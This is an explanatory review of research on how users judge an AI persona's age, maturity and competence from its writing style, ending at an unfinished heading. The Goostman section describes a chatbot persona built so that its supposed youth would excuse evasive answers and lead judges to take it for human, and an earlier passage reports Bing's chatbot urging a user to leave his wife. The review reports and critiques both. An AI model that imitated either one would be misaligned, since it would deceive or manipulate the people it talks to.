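# How users infer maturity and competence from an AI persona's writing style

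## How readers form an impression of a writer, human or machine

Readers guess a writer's age, education and grasp of the subject partly from features that have little to do with content, such as spelling, slang and formality. They can do the same with chatbots that run on large language models (systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing). Most of these chatbots also have a persona, a consistent character conveyed by a name, a role description and a manner of writing. A developer can change how the persona writes without changing the system's knowledge much. Research on how users judge such personas draws on social psychology, linguistics and the study of human–computer interaction.

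Suppose someone in a mountain cabin, 1,500 metres up, asks why the pasta is still hard. Here is one answer in three versions:

- "yeah so waters gonna boil at like 95 C up there cuz theres less air pressure, ur pasta just needs a few more mins lol"
- "Water boils at about 95 °C up there because the air pressure is lower, so your pasta needs a few more minutes."
- "At that elevation, reduced atmospheric pressure lowers the boiling point of water to approximately 95 °C; one should accordingly extend the cooking time of pasta by several minutes."

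All three versions give the same temperature, cause and advice, so they are equally accurate. Most readers will still picture three different writers, perhaps a teenager on a phone, a friend who cooks and someone who writes textbooks. "Cuz" and "approximately" are style cues, which are surface features that can vary while the content stays the same.

A style cue can affect what happens to the user only through a chain of steps. The reader first infers a lasting trait of the writer from the cue, such as "young", "careless" or "expert". Psychologists call this inference attribution. The attribution may alter trust, the reader's willingness to depend on the system. Trust may alter reliance, which is whether the reader accepts the answer, checks it or ignores it. Reliance then contributes to an outcome, which is a pot of pasta here and could be a diagnosis or a piece of code elsewhere.

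style cue → attribution → trust → reliance → outcome

A change at one link doesn't necessarily change the next. A reader may decide that the first writer is sixteen and still believe the answer, since a sixteen-year-old can know about boiling water. Another may distrust the answer but follow it because they have no better one. Greater reliance helps only when the answer is right. An experiment showing that people rate a chatbot as younger therefore supports a claim about attribution, but researchers would also have to measure people's decisions to support a claim about those.

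### Accent, sociolect and register

Researchers were studying how people judge speakers by the way they talk long before chatbots existed. In the matched-guise method, which the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced in Montreal around 1960, one speaker records the same passage twice, in two languages or two accents. Listeners who believe they are hearing two people rate each voice for traits such as intelligence and kindness. They rate the two recordings differently, and since the speaker and the passage are the same, the difference must come mostly from what listeners associate with the language or accent. Listeners often rate a voice well on one trait and poorly on another. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) cites research in which people judged speakers with nonstandard accents, such as Scottish accents in Britain and Chicano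 accents in the United States, to be less competent but friendly.

The three pasta answers apply the same design to writing. Readers don't get the hints of age and sex that a voice carries regardless of the words, so they may have to rely more on spelling and word choice.

Some of those cues belong to a sociolect, a variety of a language that people associate with a social group; "lol" and "ur" suggest a younger writer to many readers. Others belong to a register, the pattern of language that people associate with a situation. Chaves and Gerosa, in *The impact of chatbot linguistic register on user perceptions*, describe a situation by seven parameters: the participants, their relationship, the channel, the conditions of production, the setting, the purpose and the topic. An email to a supervisor and a text to a friend differ on several of these, so the same person writes them differently.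 Chaves and Gerosa use "style" in a narrower sense, for language that belongs to the individual character rather than the occasion. Their example of a mismatch in register is Golem, a chatbot that guides tourists through Prague in sentences copied unchanged from an online travel magazine, although a tourist on the street with a phone is in a different situation from a magazine reader.

The distinction makes experiments harder to interpret. A researcher who makes a help-desk chatbot informal changes both the sort of person it seems to be and how well its language fits a help desk. If ratings fall, either change could be the cause.

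### Warmth, competence and maturity

Much of the research sorts readers' attributions with the stereotype content model, which Fiske and colleagues developed to describe how people see social groups. In this model, people who meet a stranger want to know what the stranger intends (perceived warmth) and how capable the stranger is of doing it (perceived competence). Nine samples of people rated groups that differed in gender, ethnicity, race, class, age and disability, and many of the stereotypes were high on one dimension and low on the other. People tended to see elderly people as kind but not very able, and successful competitors as able but cold. A group's status predicted how competent people thought it was, and competition with the raters' own group predicted low perceived warmth.

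A chatbot's perceived competence is how able and knowledgeable readers think it is, regardless of its accuracy. Warmth is less clearly defined. Fiske's later overview, *Stereotype Content*, counts trustworthiness as part of warmth, along with friendliness, so a questionnaire on warmth may already measure some of the trust that a researcher hopes to predict from it. *Embodied Digital Technologies* cites critics who think two dimensions are too few, and one proposal splits warmth into morality and sociability. That split seems useful for chatbots because a chatty persona may or may not seem willing to admit its mistakes.

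An early attempt to apply the model to chatbots varied the pictures but not the writing. Seiler, Müller and Beinert (2019), in *Stereotype Content Model (SCM) and Chatbots / Conversational Interfaces*, gave some participants a chatbot with a photograph that earlier work had validated as warm and competent, and others a text-only chatbot. The photograph raised perceived competence from 3.97 to 5.01 and warmth from 3.82 to 4.59. Trust hardly differed, at 4.51 with the photograph and 4.43 without it. The photograph seems to have changed how participants judged the chatbot's traits without changing how much they trusted it, but the statistics are weak. The tests used 438 degrees of freedom to compare 88 people, which is consistent with counting each questionnaire answer as a separate person. The difference in competence would probably remain significant if each person were counted once, but a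 smaller difference in trust between this photograph and an unflattering one (4.51 against 4.15) might not.

Maturity fits neither dimension. Perceived maturity is how old, how experienced and how sound in judgement a reader takes the writer to be, and a writer can seem high in one of these and low in another. A gifted twelve-year-old is competent at algebra but immature. The stereotype of elderly people combines great age with low competence, so readers don't simply equate "older" with "abler". Sound judgement, such as knowing when to send someone to a doctor, depends on both competence and good intentions. Readers can take an age directly from a role label such as "toddler", but they could attribute a typo to youth, haste or ignorance. Researchers who ask only how competent a chatbot seems may not learn which of these explanations readers chose.

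### Computers as social actors

Most of these findings come from people judging other people. The best-known argument for extending them to machines comes from Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University, who held in the 1990s that "computers are social actors", meaning that people automatically apply social rules to computers even when they know that a computer is not a person.

People tend to soften criticism when the person they are criticising asks for it, and Nass and colleagues tested whether they do the same for a computer. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure. A computer presented 20 facts about American culture and then gave a 12-question test. It marked the same eight answers correct for every participant and displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on a list of adjectives,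 either at that computer or at an identical one in another room. Those who stayed at the first computer gave an average rating of 5.6, and those who changed rooms gave 4.5, with ten people in each group.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands and got a score of 5.7 in both rooms. Her explanation is that social behaviour from a computer was a novelty in the early 1990s but no longer is. If so, the result weakens the original theory somewhat, because Nass and colleagues attributed the effect to evolved habits of mind, which a generation's experience should not change. She also suggests that participants may now assume all computers share data online, and so were polite in both rooms. The scores fit that explanation fairly well, since both are close to the 5.6 that the original participants gave when they rated the computer on that same computer. However,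 comparing scores across thirty years and two countries is risky, and a sample of twenty can produce a large difference by chance.

Two more results count against a simple version of the theory. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people tried out handheld computers and a smartphone, and they voiced more dislikes and fewer likes when the device was present, which is the opposite of politeness. *One size fits all?* reports that people did not treat robots as considerately as they treat other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan proposed extending the theory, arguing that both people and technologies have changed. According to *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, the extended theory holds that people apply social scripts specific to media instead of scripts borrowed from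 interactions with humans. The same paper still predicts that people will respond socially to language models, because the models are new and give richer social cues than desktop computers did.

A second experiment from the Stanford group bears more directly on how people judge text. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 students rank twelve objects by their usefulness for desert survival, exchange views on each object with a computer, and rank them again. The computer showed everyone identical text. The researchers told some students beforehand that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation. These students rated the computer's information as friendlier and of higher quality than the other students did, and they moved their own rankings closer to the computer's. Calling student and computer the "blue team" had no effect. Students' beliefs about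 their relationship with the computer thus changed both their opinions and their behaviour, though after Heyselaar's result this experiment seems worth repeating too.

Research on writing style can rely on a weaker assumption than the one Heyselaar tested. Lifelong habits of interpreting language may be enough to make a person read "cuz" as a sign of youth, even if they feel no obligation to be polite to a machine. Experiments that vary a chatbot's writing can test for these habits directly.

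### Trust, reliance and calibration

*LLM or Human?* (2026) repeats the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trustworthiness is a quality of the system, which may be more or less trustworthy than its users think. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), which concerns AI systems that explain their outputs, follows the automation researchers Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It argues that questionnaires are suitable for measuring trust but not reliance. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, most studies measure self-reported trust, often with custom scales. Several studies that measured both self-reported trust and reliance found that the two measures disagreed.

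Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought AI systems were less accurate than human experts but turned to them more. One called AI "terrible at math". Another used it because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but availability plainly affects how much people rely on AI, independently of how much they trust it.

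The outcome depends on whether people rely on the right answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice; appropriate reliance requires distinguishing correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. From 729 search results, they found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving the decisions that people and AI made together.

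Calibration is the match between how much users trust or rely on a system and how often it is right. It is a looser standard than appropriate reliance. If a system gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user accepts 80 of the 100 at random, the rates match perfectly. On average, though, the user accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones, for a total of 32 errors. Accepting every answer would lead to only 20. To do better than that, the user needs some way to tell which answers are wrong.

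People seem to find it hard to tell an accurate model from an inaccurate one without outside help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The experiment varied how often the model was right and whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, participants went along with a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. An earlier group of students had averaged 47% on the questions with two options to choose from, so participants had little knowledge to check the model's answers against. The result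 may not hold for subjects that users know well, but people often consult chatbots about unfamiliar ones.

A reader in that position may judge an answer by how it is written. Whether that is sensible depends on the cue's diagnosticity, or how well it indicates accuracy. This can be measured by dividing the share of right answers that contain the cue by the share of wrong answers that contain it. Suppose again that a system is right 80% of the time, odds of 4 to 1, and that typos appear in 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The ratio is 1/4. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1 to 1, so an answer with a typo has a 50% chance of being right. If typos appear in 5% of both right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 80%, even if the typo makes the writer seem young or careless.

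## Perceived age and maturity

A reader who calls a message immature could mean that the writer is young, lacks experience or has poor judgement. Suppose a gale is forecast and three boat owners have to decide whether to go out. A nineteen-year-old who has worked on her parents' fishing boat since she was twelve stays in the harbour. A sixty-year-old who started sailing lessons last week asks his instructor what to do. A forty-five-year-old who has spent twenty years at sea goes out anyway because he promised his friends a trip. The first is young, the second is inexperienced, and only the third shows poor judgement. Anyone choosing whom to sail with should care a lot about judgement, somewhat about experience and hardly at all about age.

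*Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg et al., 2014) cites the linguist Penelope Eckert's distinction between chronological age (years since birth), biological age (physical maturity) and social age, which depends on life events. People born in the same year can write differently because they hold very different positions in society. Social age is fairly close to experience, but none of the three includes judgement.

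A chatbot never had a childhood, so a guess about its age can't be right or wrong in the way a guess about a human author's age can. The guess may still matter if the reader infers from it that the chatbot is inexperienced or has poor judgement.

A well-known example dates from February 2023, soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In a long conversation with the technology columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot said its name was Sydney. According to Fortune (2023), it also said it loved him and claimed that he was "not happily married". In The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), Roose compared it to a "moody, manic-depressive teenager", although it had reminded him of a reference librarian when he used it for ordinary searches.

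Roose described Sydney's unstable moods and bad judgement, such as urging a man it had just met to leave his wife, and didn't mention spelling or slang, so he was probably not estimating its age in years. The example shows that one system can give the same reader two very different impressions of maturity. It is only one columnist's comparison, though, and the chatbot's content changed along with its style, so nobody can tell how much the style contributed.

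### Spoken feedback and the perceived age of robots

Plane, Marvasti and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Perceived Age*, came closer to measuring how a machine's language affects its perceived age, although they used speech instead of writing. They wanted a robot that people would treat as a child, because they planned to study whether robots could learn a first language the way children do.

They recruited 21 English speakers, most of them students at Boise State University. Each participant met three systems in random order:

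- Kobuki, a robot base with a Microsoft Kinect sensor mounted on top
- Cozmo, a smaller robot with a head and animated eyes
- a dialogue system with no body, only a camera and a speaker

The participant had three coloured puzzle tiles and explained to each system how to assemble them into three shapes and what each shape was called. The robots stayed still and gave only short spoken feedback, which an experimenter controlled after leaving the room.

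In the "low" setting, the experimenter could choose "yes", "okay", "uh" or a repetition of one of the participant's words. In the "high" setting, the choices were "sure", "okay", "yeah", "oh", "I see", "uh huh", a repeated word, or any combination of these, and the system responded more often. The low feedback signalled that the system had heard something, and the high feedback that it had understood. Each participant got the same setting with all three systems.

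After each conversation, participants chose a human age for the system from seven ranges: under 2, 2–5, 6–12, 13–17, 18–24, 25–34, and 35 or older. They also chose an appropriate level of education, from preschool to postgraduate. They generally chose lower ages and school levels after low feedback than after high feedback. Cozmo seemed youngest. Nobody placed it above the 6–12 range in either setting, although one person put it in tenth grade. Participants gave Kobuki and the bodiless system similar, older ages.

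Plane and colleagues conclude that a robot's way of speaking matters as much to people's perceptions as its looks, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 58 usable questionnaires. If the random assignment was roughly even, each setting had only about ten people, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference in perceived age. Cozmo also had a young-sounding voice while the other two systems had adult voices, so participants may have judged its age by its voice. Comparing low and high feedback avoids this problem because each system kept the same voice in both settings. However, the settings differed in both how often the system responded and what it said, and either could have made it seem older.

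"Sure", "yeah" and "uh huh" are, if anything, more casual than "yes", yet they were associated with higher perceived ages. Casual language apparently doesn't make a system sound young if the system seems to follow the conversation. Participants who chose "2–5" may have meant that the system didn't understand them, which reflects ability or experience more than youth. The questionnaire also didn't let them answer that a machine has no age.

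Participants spoke to Cozmo at an average pitch of about 170 hertz, compared with 157 for Kobuki and 155 for the bodiless system. The same people spoke to all three, so they probably treated Cozmo differently, perhaps somewhat as adults treat a child. Average pitch was also higher with low feedback (164 hertz) than with high feedback (158), but different people received each level of feedback. Women's voices are typically around 80 hertz higher than men's, so one more woman in a group of ten could account for the whole difference.

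### Guessing a human author's age from text

When the author is human, researchers can compare readers' guesses with the author's real age. Nguyen and colleagues built an online game in which players read 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch Twitter user and guessed the user's age and sex. They collected 41,989 guesses about 200 users. Players who made at least seven guesses were wrong about age by 5.8 years on average. Averaging all the guesses about each user reduced the typical error to 4.8 years. Players saw the correct answer after every guess but did not improve over time.

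The players tended to overestimate the ages of the youngest users and underestimate those of older ones. The underestimates began with users in their late twenties and grew with age. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people between about 30 and 55 feel the most pressure at work to write in standard forms, so readers have few differences by which to tell a 35-year-old from a 50-year-old. Uncertainty alone could also explain part of the pattern, because a player who has little idea of someone's age does well to guess near the average, which is too high for the youngest users and too low for the oldest.

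Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, got less accurate guesses from paid workers in the United States. Nine workers each read 20 tweets by one of 826 users who had given their year of birth in a survey. A single guess was wrong by 7.3 years on average, only slightly better than the 8.6-year error from always guessing the sample's average age. Averaging the nine guesses reduced the error to about 6 years. The Dutch players had an easier task in at least one respect, because 121 of their 200 users were under twenty and the errors were smallest for young users.

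Flekova and colleagues also looked for words that misled people by testing which words went with higher or lower age guesses among users of the same real age. Slang, short colloquial words, "I" and negative emotion made users seem younger than they were. Politics, business, news and somewhat longer words such as "regarding" made them seem older. Most of these cues are related to real age, but people gave them too much weight. A group of words about golf and other sports correlated at 0.28 with guessed age but only 0.09 with real age. Angry words had essentially no relation to real age but lowered the guesses slightly.

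These results may not carry over well to chatbots, because many of the misleading cues are topics. People choose to tweet about golf, but a chatbot usually writes about golf because a user asked about it. Users who realise this would have to rely more on style, and studies of ordinary tweets can't separate style from topic.

### Spelling, formality and emoji

In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) showed 217 people born in the United Kingdom pairs of tweets that differed only in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". On average, participants guessed that the writer was 33.3 years old when the spelling was standard and 22.4 when it was not.

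Respellings that looked deliberate, such as "workin", "l8" and "funnnn", lowered the writer's guessed age by about 12 years, while apparent typos such as "certianly" lowered it by about 7.6 years. Typos had the larger effect on carefulness, which participants rated from 0 to 100. They lowered the rating by 50 to 57 points, compared with 32 to 43 for deliberate respellings. A researcher who wants a chatbot to sound immature would therefore be testing different attributions depending on which kind of spelling they chose.

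An eleven-year difference from one word is surprisingly large, and the method probably exaggerates it. Nguyen and Rosseel told participants that the study was about spelling, showed them both versions side by side and underlined the word that differed. This ensured that participants noticed the spelling, but it also encouraged them to give the two writers different ages. A single "workin" in a longer message may hardly change a reader's guess of the writer's age. Participants also disagreed about how much each respelling should matter. The correlation between one person's age differences and the average of everyone else's was only 0.25.

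Formal writing can also make a writer seem older than they are. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six language models to match three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with the ages of the students who wrote them, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote abstractly and cautiously that happiness has many interpretations and that he was content but unsure whether he was happy. The 45-year-old joked about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Claude Fable 5 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 8% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 50% and DeepSeek V4 in 90%.

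A teenager writing for a teacher has good reason to sound formal, so the style may reflect the exam setting more than the student's lasting traits. When Lee reminded the models that writers may adapt to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy across all three answers rose from 63% to 84%, although the three weakest models did not improve detectably. A human reader could make a similar correction when judging a chatbot by remembering that a bank's help desk would sound formal whoever was writing.

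The three answers show that the maturity of a writing style doesn't always match the author's age. They don't show how often this happens, since Lee studied them because they went against the stereotype. The models' errors also don't establish that people would make the same ones, because no people attempted the task. When Nguyen and Rosseel compared twelve models with human participants, the models agreed with people less about age than about formality or carefulness.

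Researchers studying emoji and age have mostly asked what readers of different ages think an emoji means. *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm* (2026) reports that people aged 18 to 25 and people over 40 read the smiling and goodbye emoji on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, in opposite ways. The older group also rated its own familiarity with emoji higher, at 9.4 out of 10 compared with 8.4, so older users may not realise that they are being misunderstood. A persona that ends its messages with a smiling emoji could therefore seem friendly to one user and sarcastic to another.

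*Respecting the Old and Loving the Young* also cites earlier studies which found that older adults judged emoticons more positively than younger adults did, and that the smiley seemed more positive the older the reader was. These findings concern how readers interpret emoticons, not how old they think the sender is. Similarly, a full stop after a one-word text message tends to make the message seem abrupt or insincere, but that is a judgement about the sender's attitude, so it is weak evidence about perceived age.

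### When users already have an age in mind

Once users attribute an age to a chatbot, age stereotypes could affect how warm and competent they think it is. *Bits and Biases* (Macieira, Costa Pinto and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying a chatbot's picture. Participants watched a recorded conversation in which a chatbot called Dave helped someone choose a wireless mouse. Everyone saw the same text, but the picture beside it showed either a young man or an older man. Participants then rated Dave's warmth and competence on nine-point scales. Because elderly people are stereotyped as kind but not very able, the researchers expected the older Dave to seem warmer and the younger Dave to seem more competent.

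| | Young Dave | Old Dave |
|---|---|---|
| **Illustrations** | | |
| Average guessed age | 28 | 59 |
| Warmth | 5.94 | 6.01 |
| Competence | 6.57 | 6.49 |
| **Realistic pictures** | | |
| Average guessed age | 27 | 45 |
| Warmth | 6.20 | 5.63 |
| Competence | 6.68 | 6.27 |

Participants rated the two illustrated Daves almost the same, although they thought one was about thirty years older. Macieira and colleagues then repeated the experiment on about 200 new people with realistic, AI-generated pictures. Young Dave now seemed warmer (p = 0.026), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. His average competence rating was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083).

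Macieira and colleagues suggest that a man who looks 45 is too young to evoke the stereotype of an elderly person. They may be right, but the illustrated Dave looked 59 and had no effect either. They attribute that result to the illustrations' lack of realism. The two experiments differed in both realism and apparent age, so neither explanation has been tested separately.

The results may also have had little to do with age. The second experiment used one young face and one older face, and the young one may have looked friendlier. A pleasant face could raise both ratings a little, which is roughly what happened. The results are therefore only weak evidence that an older persona seems less warm, and they don't show that age affects warmth but not competence. The experiments also didn't measure trust or reliance, so they don't show whether users would be more likely to buy the mouse that young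 Dave recommended.

Perceived age may also affect readers' judgments differently when it comes from a picture than when it comes from writing. The picture did not change Dave's sentences, so participants had no new reason to doubt his knowledge of computer mice. If he had seemed young because he wrote "ur" and "lol", those words might also have made him seem careless. Any drop in perceived competence could then have come from the apparent carelessness rather than the apparent age.

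### The missing experiment on text-only chatbots

Researchers do not yet seem to have asked users how old a text-only language model sounds, which is the main gap in the evidence on perceived age. Existing studies cover a machine's speech, a machine's picture and a human's writing, so a claim about how a chatbot's writing affects its perceived age has to combine their findings.

The closest experiment, *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), tested how people perceive a language model's gender. In it, 1,060 adults in the United States each had five three-minute text conversations with a model. The researchers told participants from the start that they were talking to AI, and instructed the model to come across as anything from "very masculine" to "very feminine". Participants' ratings of the model's gender followed these instructions, though the average ratings were less extreme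 at both ends. To explain their ratings, participants mentioned writing style, emotional expression and the interests that came up in conversation.

Some participants brought up age without being asked. One described a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as "like a teen girl", although the researchers had only told the model to be moderately feminine. People can evidently attribute human traits, probably including age, to text they know a machine wrote. The remark also suggests a problem for experiments on personas, because an instruction meant to change one trait may also change the perceived age. Still, participants who have just had to choose a gender for a chatbot may be more likely than ordinary users to imagine it as a particular kind of person.

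An experiment on perceived age would need to give different groups the same answers in different styles, then ask separately how old, experienced and sound in judgement the chatbot seemed. It should also let participants answer that the chatbot has no age. Telling a model to write like a child would not be enough, because this could change the content of its answers as well as the style. Announcing an age, as the makers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman did when they presented it as a thirteen-year-old boy, would not help either, because participants would then be reacting to the label.

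Findings about human writers might not apply to chatbots. People who read "2morrow" in a tweet may assume that a young person typed it, but users who read it in a chatbot's message may assume that a company designed the chatbot for young people. They might then judge the chatbot to be young without thinking that it knows less.

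## What users expect of a persona that seems young, and what they forgive

Users may decide that a young-sounding chatbot probably doesn't know much. If it then gives a good answer, they might rate the answer lower because the writer seems young, or they might be impressed that someone so young got it right. If it gives a bad answer, they might see their doubts confirmed, or they might excuse the mistake as normal for that age.

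### Assimilation and contrast

Psychologists have a theory for each reaction. According to assimilation theory, people tend to see what they expected to see, so low expectations lead to low ratings. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it departs from their expectations, so low expectations lead to high ratings whenever the experience turns out better. A simple equation covers both:

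rating = experience + k × (expectation − experience)

Here "experience" means the rating someone would give if they had no expectation. A positive k moves the rating towards the expectation (assimilation), and a negative k moves it away (contrast).

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and colleagues found both effects in 1958, when they asked people to judge weights. A reference weight close to the others drew people's judgements towards it, and a much heavier one pushed them away. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence from computing consistent with both. In one experiment, people rated a system higher if they had first read a good review of it, which fits assimilation. In interviews with users of voice assistants such as Alexa, some had stumbled on joke commands, concluded that the assistant could do more than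 it could, and later been disappointed, which fits contrast.

### One travel assistant, four descriptions

Khadpe and colleagues tested the theories by hiring five customer-support workers to pose as a travel chatbot in a text chat. Each participant planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris and had to choose a hotel and two flights. The workers looked up the options in a prepared database, kept their replies emotionally neutral and often used templates. If the database didn't cover a question, they said they didn't have the information.

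Before the chat, participants read one sentence about what the bot was "modeled after". The researchers had chosen four descriptions by asking other people how warm and competent each one sounded:

- a toddler (warm but not competent)
- an inexperienced teenager (neither)
- a shrewd travel executive (competent but not warm)
- a trained professional travel assistant (both)

A fifth group got no description. The workers didn't know which description a participant had read, so they could not adapt their service to it.

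| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Participants expected less of the toddler and the teenager than of the executive and the professional, but rated them higher after the chat. The competent labels were ahead by 0.69 in expected usability, and the incompetent ones were ahead by 0.44 in the later ratings. In the equation above, that makes k about −0.64, so each extra point of expected usability lowered the later rating by roughly two-thirds of a point. People who read no description expected 2.99, nearly as much as those who expected an executive or a professional.

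However, participants were more willing to cooperate with the bot when its label was warm (4.23 against 3.85), and they exchanged more words with it. This fits assimilation better than contrast, although warm labels did not significantly increase participants' desire to adopt the bot.

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that users tolerate gaps in a system's knowledge when they expect it to be incompetent and are harder on it when they expect it to be competent. Their results are better evidence of pleasant surprise than of tolerance or disappointment. Usability ratings rose in both groups, from 2.41 to 4.02 and from 3.10 to 3.58, so even people who expected an executive or a professional generally found the bot easier to use than they had predicted. The experiment also didn't vary how many mistakes the bot made, and the workers were experienced and did their job well, so participants had little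 to forgive. If the "toddler" had booked a flight for the wrong day, participants might have laughed it off or decided that they shouldn't have trusted it with the task.

Some of the difference may also come from how people use rating scales. Someone who gives a toddler persona 4 out of 5 for ease of use may mean that it was easy to use by the standards of a toddler. This explains intention to adopt less well, because people who rate how likely they are to use a service again have less reason to compare it with toddlers. However, nobody had to act on that intention.

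The groups were fairly small. The first experiment had 140 participants, about 28 for each description, after the researchers excluded 13 who suspected that the bot was human. They recruited 120 people for a second experiment, and a third added 80, for 340 in all. The paper's abstract gives a total of 260, which matches the first two experiments.

The second experiment used five fairly warm descriptions of the bot to test how incompetent it has to sound before people are pleasantly surprised. Average intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a young student, 3.45 for a recent graduate and 3.35 for a trained professional, with a middle schooler somewhere between the toddler and the student. The toddler scored significantly higher than the student, the graduate and the professional, who did not differ significantly from each other. Average desire to cooperate was lowest for the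 middle schooler, at 3.52, compared with 3.87 for the professional and 4.50 for the toddler.

A designer who wants a chatbot to sound like a student shouldn't count on users being pleasantly surprised. The large effect of describing the chatbot as a "toddler" resembles Sherif's finding that contrast appears when the reference point is far away. The effect may also be partly due to participants enjoying the absurdity of a toddler comparing hotel packages. The results for teenagers are less clear. The first experiment showed no sign that only the toddler description helped adoption, but 28 people per description are too few to rule that out.

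In the third experiment, people who hadn't used the bots rated how likely they were to try each one. The professional scored 3.35, the executive 2.55, the toddler 1.63 and the teenager 1.38. The bots ranked in the same order on a combined score for willingness to cooperate with them and tolerate their errors, with 3.40 for the professional, 2.20 for the executive, 1.65 for the toddler and 1.50 for the teenager. People evidently didn't expect to be lenient with a childish bot. In the first two experiments, participants came to like it after it had served them well, but the researchers had paid them to use it. Outside an experiment, most people who read "inexperienced teenager" might choose another travel site.

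Khadpe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, describing a chatbot as competent to attract users and then lowering their expectations once the conversation starts, for example by having the chatbot introduce itself as a trainee.

All three experiments varied the label but not the writing. Participants who expected a toddler read the same businesslike messages as everyone else, and the mismatch may be why the service seemed so good. Slang such as "ur" and "lol" gives users a reason to expect less of a persona, but they also have to read it in every message, which can make the experience itself worse. In the equation, if k is −0.64, lowering expected usability by 0.69 points adds 0.44 to the final rating, but making the experience 0.27 points worse would cancel that gain. The equation is too simple to take these figures literally, but a small annoyance could plausibly cancel the benefit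 of low expectations.

### Eugene Goostman and the excuse of youth

The makers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman deliberately presented it as a 13-year-old to excuse gaps in its knowledge. They also made the character a Ukrainian from Odessa who wrote English as a second language. They entered the chatbot in contests based on the Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell people from machines. In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, explained that Goostman could claim to know anything, but "his age also makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

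In London in June 2014, 30 judges each had five-minute sessions in which they chatted with a hidden human and a hidden machine at the same time. According to Communications of the ACM, Goostman fooled ten of them, or 33%. The organisers had set the pass mark at more than 30% and announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. Had Goostman fooled nine judges, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed. With only 30 judges, Goostman's long-run success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

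*Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) includes one of Goostman's ten successful conversations. The judge, a robotics expert, asked both hidden partners how heavy they were. The human answered "just over ten stone". Goostman replied that its grandfather had taught it not to reveal information about itself, then asked where the judge was from. Later it described itself as a little boy and refused to state its qualifications. The judge decided that both partners were human, even though the organisers had told the judges that one of each pair was a machine.

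An adult who answered like that would seem evasive or confused, but a boy might just seem cheeky. Critics thought this made the test too easy, and Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reports the objection that the persona masked odd responses. The objection has some force, because a program needs hardly any ability if its persona excuses enough mistakes. For example, a program that posed as a toddler hitting the keyboard could pass without being able to use English.

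Critics also rejected the pass mark. It comes from Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. On a stricter reading, a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance, and two-thirds of them identified Goostman as a machine. Warwick and Shah reply that Turing gave no other figures for the test. They also count a verdict of "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine, so some of the ten judges who failed to identify it may not have believed they were talking to a boy. They agree with the critics that passing the test isn't evidence of human-like intelligence.

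The excuse of youth also has limits. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman how many legs a camel has, it guessed three. A 13-year-old would know the answer, even if he didn't know much about tax law. Warwick and Shah object to judging the program by such online chats, because people who know they are talking to a bot are no longer taking the test. That is a reasonable defence of the contest result, but most chatbot users also know they are talking to a bot.

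Nobody seems to have entered the same program as a 40-year-old native speaker, so it's hard to say how many of the ten judges Goostman convinced were swayed by its supposed age. Even if its youth did lead some of them to overlook strange answers, they only had to decide whether a person had written the answers and didn't need to act on them. Users who need information are still left without it, even if they accept that a boy can't be expected to know it.

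### Taken for a human

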